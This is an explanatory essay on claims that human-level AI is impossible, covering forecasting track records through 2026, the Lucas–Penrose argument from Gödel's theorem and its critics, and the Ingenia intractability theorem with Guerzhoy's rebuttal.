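Long failure has sometimes correctly suggested that something was impossible before anyone could prove it. In 1775, after decades of worthless submissions, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube. It was right about all four, though physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can trisect every angle or double a cube with ruler and compasses, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle with them.

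But people had also failed for centuries to build a heavier-than-air flying machine, and a sceptic who relied on that record would have been wrong in 1903. Unlike perpetual motion, flight already had a working example. Birds showed that it was physically possible, even though they didn't show people how to do it. People already play chess, recognise friends and drive to work, so unless human minds depend on something outside physics, some physical system can do these things. That doesn't prove that a digital computer can, but anyone who wants to rule out the computer needs to identify a relevant difference between it and a brain.

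### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In recent years researchers have asked people for dated forecasts with probabilities, which makes mistakes in both directions easier to count. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests.

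The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that technology arrives sooner than people expect. The individual forecasters also did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

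The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, who have also often predicted slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and the model had solved five, so the jump is less dramatic than it sounds.

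Panellists had similar trouble predicting the length of software tasks that AI can do. In spring 2026 they forecast the longest tasks that an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers from both experts and superforecasters were about three and a half hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a new result put the figure at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

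The largest apparent error was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd warns that mathematicians have not yet validated it and might take years to do so.

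Even a careful model can give the wrong date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could afford the computation AGI might need, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises most of her premises but judges the date about twenty years too late. That is an opinion about a future event, and many experts don't share it. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave AGI, on a demanding definition, an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with 2050 as the middle date if it did.

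All of these mistakes are about timing. A researcher who predicted 2054 did not claim the goal was impossible, and being wrong by decades does not refute an impossibility argument based on a theorem. But the mistakes do weaken any claim of impossibility based only on experts' feeling that the goal is a long way off.

### Forecasts that were too fast, and limits that moved

Some predictions have overestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario that Kokotajlo and others had published in 2025, in which AI overtakes people within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later revised this to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted that the best AI would solve 85% of a set of real programming problems by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%.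 OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar mixture of overestimates and underestimates among 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. At the end of 2024, they predicted AI's performance on a difficult mathematics test almost exactly, overestimated it on the same programming problems, and underestimated it on a test of computer hacking. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

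The best-known forecasts may not be typical. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four failures among the first five predictions it settled, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But it deliberately collects "the loudest" predictions. Todd compares a wider range of groups and concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while most other people expected slower progress than occurred.

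The limits people describe in today's language models can also change quickly. Shortly before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* said that such models struggled with proofs and lacked creativity. The contest requires proofs, and within weeks Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It is harder to say whether the model was creative, because people disagree about what would count as creativity.

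Forecasting is another example. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) revisits its writer's claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the claim was probably true at the time, but that the models have since come close. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found professionals still ahead of individual AI programs in May 2026. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

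AI may still be behind top human forecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the experts its author spoke to still rated AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

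## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Most of the people who were wrong about chess, faces and driving had argued from experience or from the limits of one method. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas made an argument that looked much stronger. He used a mathematical theorem that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931 to argue that no machine of any design could do everything a human mind can do. If the argument is sound, the limit holds in principle, and no progress in computing can remove it.

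### How to build the sentence

A *formal system* consists of a language of precisely defined symbols, axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences from the axioms. The axioms and rules must be explicit enough for a program to check any proof. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

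The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives Gödel's two results. The first is that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic has sentences that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

To prove the first, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. For example, if "0" has code 1 and "=" has code 2, "0 = 0" becomes 121. The claim that one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another is then a claim about arithmetic, which the system can express.

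He also needed a sentence that refers to itself. Some formulas have a gap where a number can go. To *diagonalise* such a formula is to fill its gap with its own code number. Now take this formula, in which x marks the gap:

The system has no proof of the sentence you get by diagonalising formula x.

This formula has a code number too. The real number would be enormous, but suppose it is 5,000. Diagonalising the formula gives

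The system has no proof of the sentence you get by diagonalising formula 5,000.

But diagonalising formula 5,000 produces this very sentence, which logicians call G. G is true if and only if the system cannot prove it.

If the system could prove G, it could also check that proof step by step and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. Showing that the system also cannot disprove G requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that the logician Barkley Rosser later removed this extra assumption by choosing a different sentence.

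Adding G as a new axiom doesn't help for long, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

### Lucas's argument and Turing's reply

Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms, and the statements that the machine can produce as true would then be the theorems of a formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true. According to Lucas, a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so a mind can do something that the machine can't, whichever machine is chosen.

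Turing had already answered a version of this argument in 1950, which he called the mathematical objection. He preferred to use his own theorem because it is directly about machines. A machine that answers yes-or-no questions can be given a description of a second machine and asked whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the second machine is related to the first in a certain way, the first will either answer wrongly or never answer.

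Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He didn't think this fully settled the matter, because when a machine gets its critical question wrong, we know that it is wrong and feel superior. But he thought people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased about this. He added that we have outdone only one machine, and another may answer the same question correctly.

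Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, moves first by naming a particular machine. Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may improve the machine so that it can produce that sentence, or even build in a rule for producing one Gödel sentence after another, but the new machine is still a definite machine with its own Gödel sentence.

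This is a fair answer to Turing's last point, since anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine. But it does not answer Turing's short reply, because Lucas still has to show that a person can recognise the Gödel sentence of whatever machine the mechanist names.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the system can prove this conditional about itself. A machine can therefore follow Gödel's reasoning as well as Lucas can. To do better than the machine, Lucas must know that it is consistent.

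It can be very hard to know whether a formal system is consistent, even a simple one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved when Lucas wrote, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone adds it to Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, Peano arithmetic can confirm this by calculation, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. The enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so anyone who could see that the sentence is true could also see that Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Gödel's reasoning doesn't enable anyone to do.

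A program that matched a human mathematician would be far more complicated. In his review *Shadows of the mind* (1995), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines its code filling a volume the size of the New York telephone book. He accuses Lucas of confusing the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the very complex mathematical statement that would result from applying Gödel's theorem to a complete formal description of those methods. A mathematician may be confident of the first and have no idea whether the second is true.

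Lucas had seen that consistency was a difficulty. He argued that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people do not assert just anything, and they withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He thought that people must assume their own consistency if they are to think at all, and that it was reasonable for them to assert it. This may be reasonable as a general attitude, but people can be determined to remove contradictions without knowing that none remain. Lucas himself mentions that the informal theory of sets, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent.

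He also compared human contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions, which are not part of its design. But as Turing had pointed out, a machine that is working perfectly can still reach false conclusions. Real programs and people both do this, and both can revise what they said.

Putnam thought this important because Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can revise their answers. For example, a program can judge whether another program will ever stop by answering "no" immediately, running the other program, and changing its answer to "yes" if that program stops. Its final answer is always right, although in general nobody can tell whether its current answer is final. Strachey's proof does not rule out this program, because the proof applies to checkers that cannot revise their answers.

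Lucas maintained that his argument would still apply to a self-correcting machine, because definite rules would govern its corrections. But Gödel's theorem applies to statements that a program can list without later retracting any. Even if the machine's corrections follow rules, there may be no program that can list the statements that will survive them.

### Penrose's first argument

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, defended a version of Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He was more careful than Lucas about what people can know. A procedure is *sound* if it leads only to true statements. Penrose first concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

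Chalmers accepts that if our reasoning is a sound formal system, we cannot use that reasoning to prove that the system is sound. But our reasoning may still be a sound system that we cannot recognise as sound, so Penrose had to rule this out as well. He argued that we would have to be able to see that each basic rule of such a system is valid, since mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found dubious.

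That might be true of a neat list of axioms and rules. But Chalmers objects that the system might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement, runs for a while and eventually answers yes or no. One can rewrite any such program as axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the program. Putnam found the same gap, pointing out that Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long for anyone to write down, but had overlooked programs that people could write down without understanding them.

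Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, called it far-fetched that such an algorithm exists. He argued that our remote ancestors did no advanced mathematics, so natural selection could not have favoured an algorithm for it, although it might have favoured a general ability to understand. He also argued that even if nobody could follow an intelligent robot's finished program, its builders would know the procedures by which it had learned.

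The second reply matters more than it did in 1996, because engineers now build systems this way. But knowing how a system learned doesn't show that its conclusions are true. The makers of a language model know exactly how they trained it, and still can't guarantee that its next answer will be correct. As for evolution, a general ability to reason might itself come from a complicated algorithm that evolved for other purposes and happens to be useful in mathematics.

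The logician Solomon Feferman criticized Penrose's argument even though he shared its conclusion. In *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, he calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but writes that the argument from Gödel did nothing to strengthen his view. He also lists technical errors. For instance, Penrose used "sound" sometimes for a system whose theorems are all true and sometimes for one that is right about a limited class of statements. Feferman did not think the errors by themselves undermined the argument, and Penrose accepted the corrections.

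### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a different argument, which Chalmers considered much better and which most reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to look at a formal system and see that it is sound. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my methods of mathematical proof. For short, suppose that I am F.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too.
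3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

In Chalmers's version, the argument assumes that I *know* I am the formal system F, so it shows only that we could never discover which system we are. Penrose replied that he needs only to suppose that I am F, which would make the conclusion stronger.

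Chalmers thinks the problem is the claim in step 2 to know that one's own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, he showed that this claim can lead to a contradiction without any mention of machines. One can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence H that means "I do not believe H". If I believe H, then H is false and I believe something false. So if my beliefs are sound, I do not believe H, which makes H true. If I also know that my beliefs are sound, I can conclude that H is true. But then I believe H, which makes it false.

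This reasoning applies whether or not the believer is a computer. If knowing one's own soundness already produces a contradiction, the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no reason to reject the supposition that I am F. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose answered that people can safely trust their own methods if they limit the statements those methods apply to. His argument needs only statements that a particular computation will never stop. He described an imaginary system that asserts every true statement of this kind and no false ones. The system can accept its own soundness without contradiction, because H is not a statement of this kind and the system never has to assert or deny it.

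That example shows that trusting oneself need not be paradoxical, but not that Penrose's own reasoning is valid, since he still has to reason about what he can prove and whether it is true. Logicians have since tried to write the argument out exactly. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows this in a straightforward way. A more roundabout version works in one theory of truth and provability, but only by relying on a feature of that theory that the paper considers pathological. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) sets out a natural system for reasoning about truth and proof, and shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in it.

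### Gödel's more cautious conclusion

Gödel believed that the human mind is not a machine, but he did not claim that his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture, he said the theorem established only that at least one of two things is true. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or no human mind could ever solve certain problems about whole-number solutions to equations.

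Suppose that the truths the mind can prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system. That system is sound, so there is a truth it cannot prove, and the mind can never prove it either. To avoid this conclusion, one has to deny that any such system exists. It may also be that the mind is not a machine and some problems are still beyond it.

Lucas and Penrose wanted to prove outright that the mind is not a machine. Gödel thought someone might do so one day, after resolving the paradoxes about truth and similar ideas. Koellner gives axioms for truth and for what an idealised mind can prove. Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these axioms, but earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the axioms do not prove that the mind is not a machine. In Koellner's system for Penrose's second argument, neither half of Gödel's conclusion can be proved or refuted.

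These results depend on Koellner's axioms, but he chose them to favour Lucas and Penrose. His idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. The argument fails even for such a mind. Real mathematicians forget things, make mistakes and die, so it is even harder to say which formal system, if any, Gödel's theorem should apply to.

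### What the argument would forbid

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas were right, the mind would not be a computer, and nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. But Lucas expected that people would one day be able to build a machine to imitate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour, and that machines would outdo people at many things. He claimed only that no single machine could imitate all of it, and he called the question each machine cannot answer niggling, even trivial. AGI, defined as a system that matches people across *nearly* all cognitive tasks, could therefore exist even if Lucas was right.

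Lucas did not rule out artificial minds altogether. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might have a mind of its own, but he would then have refused to call it a machine, because its behaviour would no longer follow from the workings of its parts. This exception does not obviously cover an ordinary computer, which remains predictable in principle however complicated its program is.

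Penrose drew the broader conclusion that the physics of the brain must include something no computer can even simulate, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he looked for it in quantum processes inside neurons. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so some program could reproduce it all. Penrose thought this unreasonable, because astronomers also have only a finite number of observations of the planets, and a program that merely listed them would not be a theory of the solar system. He added that somebody would have to understand mathematics to put the correct answers in the list. He was right that a list explains nothing, but Maudlin's point still shows that Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out any particular finite performance by a computer.

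Penrose did make a claim about performance, but it went well beyond the theorem. *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Language models now discuss mathematics fluently, including Gödel's theorem. This refutes his remark but not the logical argument, which does not depend on it.

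### Machine mathematics in 2026

Computers have also become much better at mathematics. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, some at research level. The leading models solved only a few at first, but scores have since risen steeply.

A proof requires more than a correct answer, and mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step of an argument written in its own exact language. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what its author intended. OpenAI has claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far beyond school mathematics, but mathematicians had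 not yet validated the claim when Todd wrote about it.

None of this refutes Lucas's argument. He accepted that machines might surpass people at nearly everything, and a machine could solve every problem anyone has ever set it and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

The results don't support Lucas either. When a model fails to prove something, it is usually because the problem is hard, and people may have failed at it too. To support Lucas, someone would have to write out the Gödel sentence of a particular system and show that a person can know it is true even though the system cannot prove it. We know of nobody who has done this for a language model, and it is not clear what the sentence would be. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, so no consistent formal system can prove everything they assert.

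Lean is a clearer case because it does work within a formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that neither an AI model nor a human mathematician can prove using only the system's rules.

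## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Lucas and Penrose argued that the mind does something no program can do. More recently, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that the mind may well be a program. But they present what they describe as a mathematical proof that nobody could find that program, or anything close to it, by training a machine on examples of what people do. Their argument is about machine learning, the method engineers used to disprove many earlier claims of impossibility by building programs that recognise faces and drive taxis.

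Van Rooij and colleagues argue mathematically that human-like AI is impossible to engineer in practice. They accept that it is possible in principle, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too. They think any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

### Intractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. A problem that needs 2ⁿ steps is intractable. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

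For some problems, an answer is easy to check but seems hard to find. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle may mean trying many possibilities. The class NP contains the problems whose answers are easy to check, and the class P contains the problems that are easy to solve. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists and so treat NP-hard problems as intractable, but nobody has proved this.

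Computer scientists usually show that a new problem is hard by *reduction*, which means turning a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Suppose a tourist wants to drive round five towns, visiting each once and returning to the start, using only direct roads. For large numbers of towns, deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard. Now suppose we had a fast method for finding the shortest tour given the distance between every pair of towns. We could set the distance between two towns to 1 if a direct road joins them and 2 if not. A tour has five legs, so the shortest one has length 5 if the tourist's trip exists and at least 6 if it doesn't. The fast method would therefore solve the tourist's problem quickly too, so if that problem is intractable, finding shortest tours is as well.

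The reduction works only if the claimed method can handle any table of distances, including our made-up one. If the towns all lie along one straight road, the shortest tour is obviously to drive to one end, then to the other, then back. A method that handled only straight roads would not help the tourist, so the reduction gives no reason to think such a method is impossible.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

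Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it. They call her task *AI-by-Learning* and define it with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n binary digits |
| b | A behaviour, also written as a string of binary digits |
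| D | The distribution from which Ingenia draws pairs of s and b, which fixes how likely each pair is |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| Bₛ | The behaviours that a person might show in situation s |
| A | The algorithm that Ingenia produces, which gives a behaviour A(s) for each situation |
| K | The greatest length allowed for the program that encodes A |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A must beat chance |
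| δ(n) | The probability with which Ingenia's method must succeed |

Ingenia can draw as many pairs from D as she has time for. With probability at least δ(n), she must find an algorithm A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the share of all behaviours that are human-like in that situation, which is the success rate of blind guessing.

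Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, because they need only be *non-negligible*, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. Suppose n is 100, ε(n) and δ(n) both equal 1/n², and 10 of 1,000 possible replies are human-like. Guessing then succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's algorithm would pass if it succeeded 1.01% of the time, and her method would need to produce such an algorithm only once in 10,000 attempts.

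Her data also contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable algorithm exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these favorable conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who must use messy data from the internet.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable is a reduction from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The input is a number k and examples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a single 0 or 1. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some fast program of length at most k predicts the 0 or 1 correctly every time, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than 1/2 to the power nᶜ, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is ½,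 that margin is 1/2¹⁰⁰.

A good cipher shows why it can be hard to tell a perfect rule from no rule. Suppose a short program uses a secret key to turn each string into a 0 or a 1. Anyone who has the key can predict every answer, but the answers look like coin tosses to anyone who has only examples. In the 1984 paper that founded the mathematical theory of learning, Leslie Valiant pointed out that cryptography implies limits of this kind. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that a function that passes for random is by definition one that nobody can learn in a reasonable time. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance itself is intractable.

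The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations, 0 and 1 as the only two behaviours, and k as the limit K on program length.
3. Run M on the examples many times, test each resulting algorithm on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, M has a small chance on each run of finding something better than chance, so enough runs will almost certainly find it. With a chance of one in 10,000, for example, 50,000 runs would all fail less than 1% of the time.
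5. If no program beats chance, no run can produce one that does.
6. The best algorithm's score therefore reveals which case it is, and all of this is fast if M is fast.
7. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the *Ingenia theorem*. They conclude from it that existing AIs, however impressive, "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately", and that improved ones will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building a mind from separately learned parts won't work either, because anyone who could make the parts and join them quickly would have solved the whole problem quickly. They call present AI systems "decoys" and warn psychologists not to mistake them for models of the mind.

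### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the meaning of D changes during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, M has to handle whatever examples a case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains, and these might come from a cipher and have nothing to do with people. Their appendix accordingly requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution".

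This is the same condition that applied to shortest tours. The reduction shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution, but Ingenia needs a method for only one kind, human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. Human behaviour may still be too hard to learn, but someone would have to show this from facts about people, which the proof doesn't use.

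Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human-like AI" with "image classification on ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Researchers used a version with 1,000 categories to compare programs. Every step of the proof still works after the replacement, so if the proof were valid, no machine could learn to classify these photographs. But in 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues included the right category in its five best guesses about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses. In theory, someone could still insist that the task was intractable and the researchers were extremely lucky, so Guerzhoy adds a plainly easy task, learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below a fixed level. The proof would also imply that no machine can learn this task.

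The objection also undermines the claim that a real engineer's task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard. But they also made it harder by requiring her method to work for arbitrary distributions, and nobody has shown that the first change outweighs the second.

The theorem's one restriction on D is that a fast program must be able to generate the examples. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that this matters because it means D isn't completely arbitrary. But the restriction excludes too little, since a fast program can also generate the answers of a cipher, or pages of gibberish that no person would write.

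Experiments do not support the stronger conclusions either. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which AIs looked human in loose tests and then failed strict ones, and they say the theorem predicts this pattern. But an imperfect AI could show the same pattern and still meet the theorem's standard, which is only slightly better than guessing. In ordinary conversation, a language model usually gives a reply that a person might have given, while a random string of letters would almost never pass for one. This makes it hard to believe that today's models fail to match human behaviour even approximately. No such observation can refute the theorem itself, however, because it is about what happens as situations grow ever larger.

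Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still tell psychologists that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale.

The theorem may be correct as a statement about learning from arbitrary data. In that form, as Guerzhoy notes, it means only that some easily computed functions cannot be learned in a reasonable time, which researchers have accepted since Valiant's paper. A gap in a proof does not show that its conclusion is false. Guerzhoy says he has not proved that machines can learn to be human-like, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

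### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour in particular is intractable to learn, and Guerzhoy describes several obstacles. One is that nobody has a mathematical definition of "human-like". A reduction has to turn each case of a known hard problem into a case of learning human behaviour. Mathematicians need an exact description of what human behaviour includes to prove that a reduction does this.

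The vagueness also obscures the difference between human-like and human-level AI. Deep Blue played chess better than any person, but it did not choose moves the way people do. AGI means matching people at tasks, so a system might qualify even if it often behaved in ways no person would.

Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. Someone with a secret key, a pencil and enough time could work through a cipher by hand, producing human behaviour that no machine could learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that records of the person's intermediate steps might make the problem much easier. If the records leave out both the steps and the key, the task is impossible but uninteresting, because no human observer could predict the answers either, and failing at it would not make a machine less capable than people.

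The most serious obstacle is *inductive bias*, the set of assumptions that leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others. Suppose a lamp has three switches. It lights when only switch 1 or only switch 3 is on, but stays off when only switch 2 is on. A learner that assumes nothing about the wiring cannot predict what the lamp will do in the other five settings. Another learner might assume that the lamp depends on some unknown group of switches and lights when an odd number of them are on. It can then work out from the three examples that the group is switches 1 and 3, and predict every setting. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, but a learner that makes this assumption needs only about 100 well-chosen examples.

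The assumption helps only if the lamp works that way. Convolutional neural networks, the kind Krizhevsky and colleagues used, have a bias that suits photographs. They apply the same detectors for small patterns, such as edges, to every part of the picture, so a network that has learned to detect a whisker in one corner can detect it in another. Some other bias might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy grants that we may never find it, but says nobody has proved mathematically that we won't.

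More fundamentally, such a proof is hard to find because a fast learning method always exists for any single distribution that a program can generate. The method ignores the data and prints out that program. If the mind is a computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then such a method exists for human behaviour, even if nobody could ever discover it. So a proof that no fast method exists has to cover many distributions at once, and then give a reason why the human one should be as hard to learn as the hardest of them.

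Children are a less artificial example. They learn to talk and behave like the people around them from far fewer words than a language model receives in training. They start with brains that evolution has shaped for the job, which is a strong inductive bias, and they can ask questions and try things out. If what goes on in a child's brain is a computation, at least one practical method of learning human behaviour exists. Engineers may not be able to find it, but its existence would count against the idea that the data make the task hopeless for every method.

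Guerzhoy (2026) makes a bolder argument about evolution in a later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language, and producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe, and concludes that arguing against language models by assuming that P and NP differ may beg the question. This is less convincing than his rebuttal. Intractability concerns how quickly a problem's difficulty grows with its size, so solving it once, at one size, after billions of years, would not make P equal NP. Researchers have often solved large cases of NP-hard problems. In 2006, for example, a team found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points.

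### No free lunch

The lamp also illustrates the "no free lunch" theorems, which underlie Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. After the three examples, five settings of the switches remain untested. The lamp could be on or off in each, so it could behave in 2⁵, or 32, ways. In any untested setting, it is on in 16 of these and off in the other 16. Any prediction for that setting is therefore right in exactly half the cases, so averaged over all 32, the clever learner does no better than one that tosses a coin.

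David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia prove a related result, that every learning algorithm "fails on at least one distribution". Both results are sound, but like Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem they apply to people as much as to machines, so if they ruled out learning by machines, they would also rule out learning by children.

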